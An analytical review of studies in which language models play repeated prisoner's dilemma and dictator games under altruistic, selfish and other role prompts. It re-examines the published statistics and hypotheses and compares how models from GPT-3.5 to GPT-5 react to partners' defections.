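The 2023 study, *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics*, had a "mixed-motivation" group instead of a cooperative one: a pragmatic manager, a resourceful scientist and an ethical investor. Phelps and Russell had GPT-4 write the role prompts for GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model. Under each of the fifteen prompts, GPT-3.5 played each of the four partners in 30 separate chats, at a low temperature of 0.2. Cooperating always meant choosing "project green", and defecting meant choosing "project blue". After each round, the model received its partner's choice but not either player's earnings.

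The table gives the average cooperation frequency.

| Role prompts | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Tit for tat, opens with cooperation | Tit for tat, opens with defection | All partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Control | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mixed-motivation | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Selfish | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
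| Competitive | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The role prompts worked on average. All three altruistic characters cooperated in at least 82% of rounds with every partner. The philanthropist cooperated in 91% of rounds even with a partner that always defected, so it finished with less than $2 on average, while the partner finished with about $40.

The selfish characters' play looks like the reverse of reciprocity. They cooperated in 29% of rounds with a partner who always defected and almost never with one who always cooperated. Selfishness can't fully explain this, because 13 of the 15 prompts produced more cooperation with the constant defector than with the constant cooperator. The ethical investor showed the largest gap, cooperating in 51% of rounds with the cooperator and 94% with the defector.

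Phelps and Russell called this pattern unexpected and took it as a sign that the model struggles to turn altruism or selfishness into a conditional strategy. But they had predicted it for the selfish characters. One of their eight hypotheses was that selfish and competitive players would cooperate less with a tit-for-tat partner who opens with cooperation than with one who opens with defection. Selfish players' cooperation averaged 0.00 with the first and 0.30 with the second, yet Phelps and Russell list the hypothesis as unsupported. Another hypothesis was that selfish players would cooperate less with a constant cooperator than with a constant defector or a tit-for-tat player. The results fit this too, except that cooperation averaged 0.00 with both the constant cooperator and one of the tit-for-tat partners. Phelps and Russell list the hypothesis that every group would differ from the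 controls as supported, although the mixed group averaged 0.52 and the controls 0.53.

The selfish characters cooperated equally often with the constant defector and with the tit-for-tat partner who opens with defection, although only the tit-for-tat partner returns every cooperative move in the next round. A shrewd selfish player might also exploit the cooperator and occasionally cooperate with a defector as a test, but should cooperate more once a test succeeds. The selfish characters showed no sign of learning from such tests.

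### The partner's first move

The tit-for-tat games show that "cooperate with defectors" does not correctly describe the selfish policy either. When a selfish character defects in round one against a tit-for-tat partner who opened with cooperation, the partner defects from round two onwards, exactly as the constant defector does. The published figures imply that the selfish characters made only one cooperative move in these 90 games. They would have made dozens if they had responded to defection by cooperating about a third of the time, as they did with the constant defector.

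Every group cooperated with the tit-for-tat partner at almost the same rate as with the constant partner who made the same opening move. The ethical investor cooperated in 94% of rounds with the tit-for-tat partner who opened with defection, so that partner must have cooperated in nearly every later round. But the investor cooperated in only about half of rounds with a partner who cooperated from the start.

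Two explanations seem possible. The model may have settled on a course after hearing about its partner's first move and then repeated itself. In the one transcript that Phelps and Russell print, an entrepreneur who faces a constant cooperator chooses project blue, then blue "again", then "once again", and so on to the end. Alternatively, the program may not have run tit for tat as described. Records of individual moves, unlike averages, could show which explanation is right. Phelps and Russell announced the draft in a forum post, *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics*, where they called the evidence preliminary, asked for critique and pointed readers to the code and raw data.

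### Three neutral prompts, two kinds of play

The control group's average of 0.53 combines players who behaved very differently.

| Control prompt | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Tit for tat, opens with cooperation | Tit for tat, opens with defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
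| Blank | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The psychology participant prompt has a partner effect of 0.61, by far the largest of the fifteen, while the helpful assistant prompt has one of −0.15. Neither prompt mentions generosity or self-interest, so a researcher could have used either as the only control, and would have reached opposite conclusions about the model's default behaviour depending on which one they chose.

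Phelps and Russell found that the psychology participant played most like real people, and inferred that GPT-3.5 has some knowledge of human behaviour in this game. However, the participant's policy was harsher than tit for tat. Its median cooperation frequency was 1 with both partners who opened with cooperation and 0.17, or one round in six, with both who opened with defection. The grim trigger would produce exactly these frequencies, whereas tit for tat would have produced 0.5 with the last partner.

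This prompt also accounts for all 15 of the study's missing games, including nine of the prompt's 30 games with the constant defector, so the 0.32 is based on only 21 games. If the model had cooperated throughout those nine, the figure would be 0.52, and the partner effect would still be large.

### The enlarged study

For the second study, Phelps and Russell replaced the mixed-motivation group with a cooperative one and stopped relying on a single wording. They varied six incidental features of the prompt:

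- whether the model had to explain each choice
- whether the projects had colours, number words or numerals as names
- which of the two names meant cooperation
- whether the prompt mentioned defection or cooperation first
- whether the partner was "he", "she" or "they"
- whether the text was in capitals, lower case or normal type

These features can combine in 216 ways. For each of the 15 role prompts, Phelps and Russell drew 30 combinations at random and treated each as one simulated participant, giving 450 participants. Each participant played each of the four partners three times at every combination of two temperatures (0.1 and 0.6) and three versions of GPT-3.5 (released by OpenAI in March, June and November 2023). That makes 72 games per participant and 32,400 in total, of which 29,146 produced a usable result. The program now also reported both players' earnings after every round.

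The last two columns of the next table show the share of each group's games that are missing, and the group's average if the missing games all count as full defection or as full cooperation.

| Role prompts | Average, 2023 | Average, enlarged study | Missing games | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.90 | 0.67 | 7% | 0.62–0.69 |
| Cooperative | – | 0.62 | 4% | 0.59–0.64 |
| Control | 0.53 | 0.56 | 15% | 0.48–0.63 |
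| Selfish | 0.15 | 0.41 | 10% | 0.37–0.47 |
| Competitive | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14% | 0.29–0.43 |

The gap between altruistic and selfish characters fell from 0.75 to 0.26. A gap would remain whatever the results of the missing games, since the lowest possible altruistic average is well above the highest possible selfish one. The full ranking of the groups is less certain because the control group's range overlaps with the cooperative group's and just touches the altruistic group's, and the selfish and competitive ranges also overlap.

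The role also predicted much less about any single game. In 2023 the middle half of the selfish group's games spanned 0.33 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the enlarged study they spanned 0.83, so a selfish character there might well cooperate in nearly every round of one game and in none of another.

### Reading the regression

Phelps and Russell used a regression to predict how many of the six rounds a participant cooperates in from the role group, the partner, the model version and every combination of the three. The regression gives each participant its own baseline and allows the number of cooperative rounds to vary more between games than it would if the six choices were independent.

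The regression works in odds, the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting. An *odds ratio* is the number by which the odds are multiplied when one condition replaces another. In the June version, a typical control participant facing a constant defector has odds of 0.62. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so this participant's probability of cooperating is 0.62/1.62, or 38%. The odds ratio for replacing the defector with a constant cooperator is 3.18, which raises the odds to 0.62 × 3.18, or 1.97, and the probability to 1.97/2.97, or 66%. The change in probability depends on the starting rate. The same ratio would raise the rate of a player who already cooperates 90% of the time only to 97%.

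(Phelps and Russell name the tit-for-tat partner who opens with defection as the baseline for these ratios. The ratios agree with their own pairwise comparisons only if the baseline is the constant defector.)

The personal baselines matter a great deal. Their standard deviation is 0.99 on the regression's log-odds scale, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 2.7. A participant whose baseline is that far above the typical control participant's would cooperate with a constant defector 62% of the time instead of 38%, which is nearly as large a change as replacing the defector with a cooperator. The baselines combine the effect of incidental features, such as capital letters, with differences between the three role prompts in a group, so Phelps and Russell were right to randomise the wording.

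They also tried regressions that let each participant react differently to the partner, but none converged. Their results therefore show that wording affects the average cooperation level, but not whether it also affects how a character responds to its partner.

### Conditional cooperation, with little forgiveness

The cooperative characters cooperated more with a constant cooperator than with a constant defector, which the 2023 characters mostly had not done. The cooperative characters' odds of cooperating were 3.7 to 6.3 times as high with the cooperator as with the defector, depending on the version, compared with 2.7 to 3.5 times as high for the control group. Phelps and Russell suggest that conditional cooperation may be the default behaviour of GPT models in such games, and that a cooperative role only strengthens it somewhat.

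Phelps and Russell had expected cooperative characters to play roughly tit for tat. That would mean cooperating three times as often with the tit-for-tat partner who opens with defection as with the constant defector (0.5 against 0.17). But cooperation rates with these two partners did not differ significantly in any version. They conclude that the characters were more forgiving of constant defectors than expected.

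The same result can also mean that the characters were *less* forgiving of a partner who defected once and was then willing to cooperate. A simple calculation for the control group in the June version supports this reading. Suppose a player reacts only to the partner's last move, strongly enough to produce the observed rates with the two constant partners. If this player also cooperates half the time in round one, its rates with the tit-for-tat partners follow, because each partner returns the player's own moves. (Other assumptions about round one change these predictions by only a percentage point or so.)

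| Partner | Rate from the regression | Rate for a player who reacts only to the last move |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 66% | 66% |
| Tit for tat, opens with cooperation | 69% | 57% |
| Tit for tat, opens with defection | 41% | 49% |
| Always defects | 38% | 38% |

The model's rates with the two tit-for-tat partners are close to those with the constant partners and far from the predictions. As in 2023, the partner's opening move seems to have determined most of what followed. A group in which some players follow the grim trigger and others ignore their partner would produce this pattern. Fontana and colleagues' analysis of GPT-3.5 also identified the grim trigger as the best match against partners who often defect. Conditional cooperation of this kind would be a problem in practice, because a single early defection, even an accidental one, could end cooperation with a partner who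 is willing to resume it.

### Altruists and selfish characters by model version

The regression's coefficients also give approximate cooperation rates for typical participants in the other groups. Each cell shows the rate with a constant defector on the left and the rate with a constant cooperator on the right.

| Role prompts | March version | June version | November version |
|---|---|---|---|
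| Altruistic | 51% / 70% | 49% / 83% | 82% / 89% |
| Selfish | 32% / 54% | 23% / 35% | 34% / 44% |
| Competitive | 26% / 24% | 21% / 23% | 28% / 37% |

In the November version, altruistic characters come close to cooperating unconditionally. Phelps and Russell report no statistically significant difference between how these characters treat constant defectors and constant cooperators, but this depends on an unusually strict cut-off. They count a result as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one) is below 0.0001, and for this comparison it was 0.0002. The other three comparisons between a partner who opens with defection and one who opens with cooperation were all significant at this cut-off.

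Phelps and Russell chose the strict standard because a study this large can detect trivial differences. That is sensible, but a difference can be real even if it misses the cut-off. The size of the difference is more informative. Altruistic characters cooperated about seven percentage points less with a defector in the November version, compared with 34 points in the June version.

Phelps and Russell conclude that the newest version has a better operational understanding of altruism. They suggest that this comes from further training on human judgements of the model's answers, which they describe as the main difference between the versions. However, the results did not improve steadily, as such training might predict. Altruistic characters became more sensitive to defection from March to June, with the gap growing from 19 to 34 points, before it shrank in November. The study also does not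 separate the effect of this training from that of any other changes OpenAI made.

Which version is better also depends on how an altruist should behave. The June version plays altruism best under the 2023 hypothesis that altruists would cooperate more with a cooperator than with a defector. The evidence for progress that does not depend on this choice is the difference in cooperation between altruistic and selfish characters. With a constant defector, altruistic characters cooperated 19 percentage points more than selfish ones in the March version, 26 in the June version and 48 in the November version.

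In the June version, selfish characters cooperated about 46% of the time with the tit-for-tat partner who opens with cooperation, but only 35% with the constant cooperator. These partners differ only in that tit for tat punishes defection, so punishment seems to have made the characters more cooperative, which fits their description. Competitive characters showed the same pattern, at 38% and 23%, although Phelps and Russell report the direction the wrong way round in their text. Still, a selfish player who knew both partners' rules would have cooperated 83% of the time with tit for tat and never with the constant cooperator. In the March and November versions, selfish characters showed no clear difference between the two partners.

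### The dictator game

Every simulated participant also played a dictator game, choosing how much of $4 to give away in whole dollars. The instructions resembled those of the repeated game. Most participants gave either nothing or half, so Phelps and Russell used an ordinal regression, which treats the gifts as ranked categories and doesn't assume that the answers cluster around an average.

| Role prompts | Average share given | Median share given |
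|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 50% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 50% |
| Control | 18% | 0% |
| Selfish | 5% | 0% |
| Competitive | 3% | 0% |

The roles differed more clearly than in the repeated game, and the pattern was similar in all three versions. Altruistic and cooperative characters gave significantly more than the controls, while selfish and competitive characters gave significantly less. The cooperative prompts had a much clearer effect here than in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because the control characters already cooperated often in that game but usually gave nothing in this one.

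Altruistic characters did not give significantly more than cooperative ones in any version (p = 0.83 for March, 0.06 for June and 0.76 for November), probably because both groups so often chose an equal split. That choice is odd for a "selfless" philanthropist, since someone who valued the partner's dollar more than their own would give everything away.

A single set of preferences can only just account for the altruists' behaviour in both games. Under Charness and Rabin's formula, a player who stops at an equal split must put a weight below 0.5 on the partner's payoff when behind, while one who cooperates with a known defector in a single round must put a weight above 0.43 on it. The November altruists mostly did both, so their weight would have to fall between 0.43 and 0.5. Their cooperation may instead have been an attempt to get the defector to cooperate in later rounds, or the model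 may have applied a different idea of goodness to each game, sharing equally in one and choosing the cooperative project in the other.

### The ten hypotheses

Phelps and Russell count three of their ten hypotheses as supported, four as partly supported and three as not supported.

| | Hypothesis | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every group differs from the controls | Partly | Cooperative characters played the repeated game much like controls |
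| 2 | Altruistic characters cooperate most | Partly | True of the repeated game, but no significant lead in the dictator game |
| 3 | Cooperative characters cooperate more than selfish and competitive ones | Supported | True in both games |
| 4 | Cooperation is higher in the repeated game than in the one-shot game | Supported | True of every group's average |
| 5 | The three model versions cooperate equally | Not supported | They differed, especially in the altruistic group |
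| 6 | Altruistic characters cooperate at a high rate with every partner | Partly | Only in the November version |
| 7 | Selfish characters cooperate as little as possible with every partner | Not supported | They cooperated in 41% of rounds overall |
| 8 | Cooperative characters cooperate more with partners who open with cooperation than with tit for tat opening with defection | Supported | True in all three versions |
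| 9 | Cooperative characters cooperate more with tit for tat than with a constant defector | Not supported | True only if tit for tat opens with cooperation |
| 10 | Competitive characters cooperate little with every partner, but more than selfish ones | Partly | The partner had no significant effect in two versions, and competitive characters cooperated less than selfish ones in all three |

The evidence for Hypothesis 4 is weaker than its verdict suggests, because the test compares two different quantities. The score in the repeated game is the share of rounds in which the player cooperates, and the score in the dictator game is the share of the money given away. A fair-minded player who always cooperates and splits the money equally scores 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Generosity also costs less in the prisoner's dilemma, where giving up $2 brings a cooperating partner $5. The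 result therefore doesn't show that repetition made the model more cooperative. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs would have been the right comparison.

The failure of hypothesis 7 reflects a problem with the hypothesis more than with the model. Hypothesis 7 contradicts Phelps and Russell's own conjecture that selfish characters cooperate in order to exploit, as does hypothesis 10, which predicts that selfish characters cooperate less than competitive ones. Selfish characters averaged 0.41 and competitive ones 0.34, which agrees with the conjecture, and the regression puts selfish characters significantly higher in all three versions.

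This does not establish that the selfish characters were being strategic. Someone who builds trust in order to exploit it cooperates early and defects late, but a six-round total doesn't show the order of the moves. Two results also count against the idea. In the March version, selfish characters cooperated about half the time with a partner they could have exploited throughout without retaliation. In two of the three versions, they also treated that partner no worse than a tit-for-tat partner.

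### What removed the reversal

In the 2023 study the selfish characters had a partner effect of −0.29, but in the enlarged study the effect was positive in every version. Phelps and Russell changed several things at once between the two studies, so no experiment isolates the cause of the reversal, and what follows is inference.

The model version probably doesn't explain the reversal. The first study came out in May 2023, before the June and November versions existed, so it almost certainly used the March version, which showed no reversal in the enlarged study. Temperature probably doesn't explain it either, because the first study's temperature of 0.2 lies between the two settings used later, and switching between those made no detectable difference.

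If the March version is the right comparison, most of the change was in how selfish characters treated cooperators. Their cooperation rose from almost zero to about 54% with constant cooperators, but only from 29% to about 32% with constant defectors. The earlier figures are plain averages and the later ones are the regression's estimates for a typical participant, but that difference cannot account for such a large rise. The selfish characters looked more reciprocal because they had become less selfish. In 2023 they earned almost the maximum $42 from the constant cooperator, and in the enlarged study they earned several dollars less.

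Randomised labels could explain part of this. If the model tends to choose a certain colour, or the first option it reads, fixed labels always turn that tendency into the same move. When the labels vary, the tendency produces cooperation in some games and defection in others, which pulls extreme averages towards one half. The altruistic average did fall from 0.90 to 0.67, and the selfish and competitive averages rose from about 0.15 to 0.41 and 0.34 respectively. But this tendency can only weaken a reversal, not turn it into ordinary reciprocity.

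Reporting the payoffs could have made exploitation more obvious, because a character who cooperates with a defector is now told that it earned nothing and its partner earned $7. This could explain why the altruistic group's cooperation with constant defectors fell from 92% to about 51% in the March version. It doesn't explain why selfish characters cooperated more with cooperators, since they would now be told after each defection that they had earned $7 by exploiting their partner.

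Asking for explanations may have had that effect. A model that has to justify its choice might write that mutual cooperation benefits both players, and then cooperate. But only about half of the participants had to explain their choices. If explanations alone had raised selfish participants' cooperation with partners who always cooperated from zero to 54%, the selfish participants who had to explain would have had to cooperate in essentially every round.

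Several of these changes probably worked together. Phelps and Russell's data record which labels each participant saw and whether it gave explanations, so a researcher could test those two factors without new games. Testing the payoff reports would require new games, because every participant in the enlarged study received the reports.

### Two instructions in one prompt

The altruistic results are hard to interpret because the prompts set goals that can conflict with an altruistic role. In both studies, the prompt for the repeated game includes the statement that "the object is to earn as much money as possible". The dictator game's prompt is even blunter, since the object there is to "earn money for yourself".

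Phelps and Russell acknowledge the tension and defend the wording. They wanted any difference between groups to come from the role prompts alone, and they regard earning money as the basic instruction of all economic games. This defence works for comparisons between groups, since everyone received the same instruction, but not for judgements about a single group. An altruist who gives half the money may be following a norm of fairness, or may be compromising between a selfless role and the instruction to earn money. The hypothesis that altruistic characters would cooperate at a high rate with every partner concerns a single group, so its failure in the March and June versions could reflect obedience to the instruction to earn money as much as a poor grasp of altruism.

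The word "investment" may have had a similar influence, because it suggests a setting where people expect to seek a return. At a reviewer's suggestion, Phelps and Russell ran a small additional study comparing "investment" with "donation" and with neither word, and found modest but statistically significant effects. The comparison kept the instruction to earn money. Replacing that instruction would have tested more directly whether the altruists were holding back because of it.

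## Repeated games with later models: adapting to the other player

GPT-3.5 often played as if only its partner's first move mattered. Later models mostly react to their partners more sensibly, but they still make mistakes. GPT-4 answered a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game. Two models tested in 2026 cooperated far more when told that they were selfish than when told that they were cooperative.

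### A single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) studied how models without a role prompt react to a defection. They had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with each other and with three scripted partners. The newest of these models date from 2023. In each round, both players earned 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

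One partner always cooperated, and another always defected. A "one-time defector" defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, to test whether a model would start cooperating again. The table gives the share of rounds in which each model cooperated.

| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | One-time defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| text-davinci-003 | 10% | 60% | 90% |
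| Claude 2 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| text-davinci-002 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Text-davinci-003 showed the same reversed reciprocity as GPT-3.5's selfish characters, and three of the other models hardly responded to their partner. GPT-4 did respond, but it cooperated with the one-time defector only in round one.

GPT-4's results against the one-time defector and the constant cooperator fit the grim trigger better than deliberate exploitation. The one-time defector never retaliates, so GPT-4 earned 90 points by continuing to defect, whereas tit for tat would have earned 74. Continuing to defect was therefore not necessarily a mistake, and that result alone could be shrewd exploitation. But GPT-4 also cooperated in all ten rounds with the constant cooperator, earning 80 points when defecting throughout would have earned 100. A player looking for someone to exploit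 would have exploited that partner too.

Akata and colleagues then varied the order and names of the options, the units of payment, the cover story, the stated goal and the length of the game, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving. Two additions to the prompt did change its play. When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the maximum of 95 points. It evidently exploits a partner when the prompt implies that the partner will not respond to its choices. When told instead that players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after the defection. This addition leaves the payoffs unchanged but gives the model a reason to treat the defection as an accident.

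### Tracking the history without using it

A model may respond badly because it cannot follow the history of the game, or because it follows it but disregards it when choosing a move. Its moves can look the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to ask the model about the history separately.

Akata and colleagues did this with the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two players earn points only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. When they match, the player who prefers that option earns 10 points and the other earns 7. GPT-4's scripted partner alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game so that both get their turn. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so it matched its partner in half of the rounds and earned 50 points. Following the alternation would have earned it 85.

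When asked to predict its partner's next move, however, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round five onwards, or from round three when the prompt presented the game as one between two other players. It used these predictions only when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. It then began to alternate from round five.

The Battle of the Sexes results are the clearest evidence that a model can track a partner and still fail to adapt. They are stronger evidence than the prisoner's dilemma results because GPT-4 lost points by not adapting, so selfishness cannot explain the failure. When 195 people played both games against GPT-4, asking the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own clearly improved both coordination and scores in the Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation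 but made no detectable difference to the people's scores.

In Fontana and colleagues' games, Llama 2 went back to cooperating with a player who always defected, but only when the prompt contained a long history. This is a better candidate for a failure to keep track of the game. Long histories don't confuse every model, since Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played the same way however much history they saw. GPT-3.5 was, however, much slower than Llama 3 to start defecting.

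More recent models seem to track the other player's behaviour well, at least over short periods. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that when an opponent changed strategy mid-game, language models responded within a few rounds, as fast as people or faster.

### Partners who defect at random

A one-time defector shows how a model reacts to one event. Fontana and colleagues' random partners show how it reacts to more or less hostility. The newest of the three models, Llama 3, came out in 2024. Fontana and colleagues ran 100 games at each level of hostility and described each model's play with five scores:

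- *nice*: the player is not the first to defect
- *forgiving*: it returns to cooperation after a defection
- *retaliatory*: it answers an unprovoked defection at once
- *troublemaking*: it defects although the partner has just cooperated
- *emulative*: it copies the partner's last move

Tit for tat is nice, forgiving and retaliatory, but none of the three models showed all three qualities with any partner. All were usually nice. With partners who defected more than half the time, they retaliated often and rarely forgave. With friendlier partners, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 became more forgiving, but Llama 3 rarely forgave any partner who defected at all and still scored as troublemaking.

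Fontana and colleagues call Llama 3 exploitative, but both exploitation and a lasting reaction to one defection can raise its troublemaking score. If a grim-trigger player's opponent defects in round five, each later defection by that player counts as troublemaking when it follows a cooperative move by the opponent. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with the opponent that always cooperated, the easiest one to exploit. It therefore looks more like GPT-4, which is cooperative until the first defection and hostile afterwards.

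These experiments also give the model little reason to forgive. The random partner and the one-time defector play the same way whatever the model does, so a model told to earn as many points as possible should defect. A better test of forgiveness would use Phelps and Russell's tit-for-tat partner who opens with defection, because forgiving that partner earns more points.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on both results to describe how language models play the prisoner's dilemma. Both results come from tests of models from 2022 to 2024 without role prompts.

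### Personality scores as role prompts

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, gave models personality descriptions and had them play a repeated dilemma. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, with GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum. Under each description, each model played 100 ten-round games with each of five partners: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, a random player, tit for tat and the grim trigger. The last two opened with cooperation. A player scored 5 points for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

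The descriptions used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) that psychologists score with questionnaires. Each of the three models first completed such a questionnaire 20 times. Their average scores for agreeableness were between 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for people. The models then played without a description, with their own average scores, and with one score changed to 1 or 5. The prompt also explained each score in words, such as "highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest" for an agreeableness of 1.

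Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any partner, and GPT-3.5 cooperated less than under any other description. When it was set to 5, GPT-4o cooperated more with the constant defector and the random player, and its average payoff was lower than under any other description. GPT-5's cooperation with those two partners increased less. The other four traits had little effect, except that extraversion slightly affected GPT-3.5, so changing a number in the description was not enough by itself to change how the models played.

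However, this was an easy test of translating a character into moves. The prompt called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", and described an agreeableness of 5 as "highly cooperative and trusting". A model could match those words without considering the payoffs. Phelps and Russell prevented this by using neutral labels.

The selfish character also played badly by selfish standards. Against tit for tat, constant defection earns 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32. GPT-5 often played the better sequence when it had no description, so telling it to put self-interest first lowered its score by 18 points compared with those games. The description also called the character competitive, and a pure competitor would be indifferent between the two sequences, as in Phelps and Russell's game. But if GPT-5 chose "Defect" because the word fits an unpleasant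 character, that would explain equally well why it never responded to its partner.

GPT-5's play with its own personality scores is more impressive. It stopped defecting in the last round and cooperated almost all the time with the constant cooperator, tit for tat and the grim trigger, while its cooperation with the constant defector hardly changed. A moderate, fixed weight on the partner's payoff could explain this pattern in Phelps and Russell's game, but not with Sakai and colleagues' payoffs. With those payoffs, a player who cooperates with a cooperator in the last round gives up 2 points to bring the partner 3, which is worthwhile only if the player gives the partner's points a weight above 0.67. Cooperating with a defector gives up 1 point to bring the partner 4, so a weight above 0.25 is enough. Anyone who valued the partner's points enough to cooperate with the cooperator would therefore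 also cooperate with the defector. GPT-5's play must have depended on how the partner behaved, or on a dislike of falling behind.

### When "cooperative" leads to defection

A role prompt can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used two short role prompts, "You are cooperative" and "You are selfish". Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself with either the same role or the other one. The main results cover five models and 10,000 games in five languages.

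The prompt described a criminal interrogation, labelled the choices Option A and Option B, and gave the payoffs as penalties to minimise. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000.

Multiplying all the penalties by the same number should not change how a character plays. When the partner cooperates, cooperating adds 2 to the player's own penalty and takes 8 off the partner's, and the ratio stays the same if these figures become 0.2 and 0.8. An altruist who gives the partner's payoff a fixed weight would make the same choices at every scale, and so would a purely selfish player.

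The table shows cooperation under the cooperative role minus cooperation under the selfish role. A positive number means the roles worked as intended. Han and colleagues report a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, separately because Google labelled it a preview.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.58 | +0.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.46 | +0.22 |
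| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.22 | +0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.14 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.91 | −0.68 |

Qwen3 had the largest reversal, cooperating in 80% of rounds across all scales when told it was selfish and in 7% when told it was cooperative. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed the roles at both small and large scales. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not.

Han and colleagues suggest that the story leaves unclear whom a cooperative suspect cooperates with. Qwen3 and Grok may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogator, which implies betraying the other suspect. If so, they connected the role to a choice but were mistaken about who should benefit. Phelps and Russell's environmentalist raises the same problem.

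This ambiguity might also explain why the effect depends on the size of the penalties. Han and colleagues point out that the story and the role stay the same when the penalties shrink, so the words may gain influence relative to the numbers. If the words suggest helping the interrogator, smaller penalties would push a "cooperative" model towards defection. But models may also process decimals differently from whole numbers, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. A version about two business partners, with the same penalties and no interrogator, would directly test the effect of the ambiguity. A flaw in Han and colleagues' Chinese and Arabic prompts could also affect the roles, because these prompts list penalties but tell the model to maximise a reward.

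The study also compares how well a model's own last move and its partner's last move predict its next choice. The model's own move was the better predictor in all five main models, though only by a small margin for Claude. Qwen3 was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. This doesn't prove that the models' own moves influence their choices more than their partners' moves do. If a role prompt makes some players always cooperate and others always defect, a player's last move will predict its next one well in the pooled games, even if no player uses the history.

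### Five ways of failing to adapt

The examples below show six rounds of each failure, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Failure | Partner's moves | Player's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the history | C C D D C C | D D D D D D |
| Answering one defection with permanent defection | D C C C C C | C D D D D D |
| Forgiving without limit | D D D D D D | C C C C C C |
| Misreading who did what | C C D D C C | C C C C C C |
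| Drifting from an altruistic role | C C C C C C | C C C D D D |

A player that intends to play tit for tat but mistakes its own moves for its partner's will repeat its opening move until the game ends. Tit for tat opens with cooperation, so a player that forgives every defection would produce the same record, and researchers cannot identify the misreading from the moves alone.

Whether a sequence of moves is a failure depends on the role. Moves that suit a philanthropist or a selfish player can be mistakes for a character who is supposed to reciprocate.

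*Ignoring the history* was common in the older models. Claude 2 defected in at least 80% of rounds with every partner. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did something similar when their agreeableness was set to 1, though they clearly distinguished between partners under other descriptions. They can evidently use the history, so the description led them to disregard it.

Permanent defection is well documented in GPT-4 and probably explains Llama 3's play too. It is unclear whether current models still do it when playing a described role. In Sakai and colleagues' experiment, tit for tat and the grim trigger defect only if the model does so first, so we can't tell from these games whether the model would forgive them. GPT-5 without a description cooperated much less with the random player than GPT-4o did. This could be because it was unforgiving, or because it correctly judged that it gains nothing by cooperating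 with a random player. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* lists generosity among the typical qualities of how language models play, so GPT-4's extreme reaction may not be typical of its successors.

Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 forgave the other player without limit in Akata and colleagues' games. Llama 2 was less forgiving at first in Fontana and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the prompt told it to seek the most points in the long run. Among later models, GPT-4o moved towards unlimited forgiveness when its agreeableness was 5, and GPT-5 did so less.

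*Misreading who did what* is the easiest failure to check for. Researchers can ask the models comprehension questions, like those that Fontana and colleagues' models mostly answered correctly. The papers on the newer role-prompt experiments report no such questions. Han and colleagues checked that their program had recorded the penalties correctly, but they note that this does not test whether the models understood the game.

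*Drifting from the role* has been tested least. Phelps and Russell's games lasted six rounds, and the newer games with roles lasted ten. Cooperation declined during Han and colleagues' games, but half of their pairs combined a selfish player with a cooperative one, so players reacting to each other could have produced the decline. Llama 2's return to cooperation after dozens of rounds shows that a short game can miss a large change, though Llama 2 had not been given a role. A long game with a scripted partner and a role prompt would fill this gap, especially if the experimenter repeated the role prompt before every round in half of the games. If the repetition stopped the drift, the cause was probably the original prompt's fading influence rather than a change in how the model interpreted the role.

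### The description against the default

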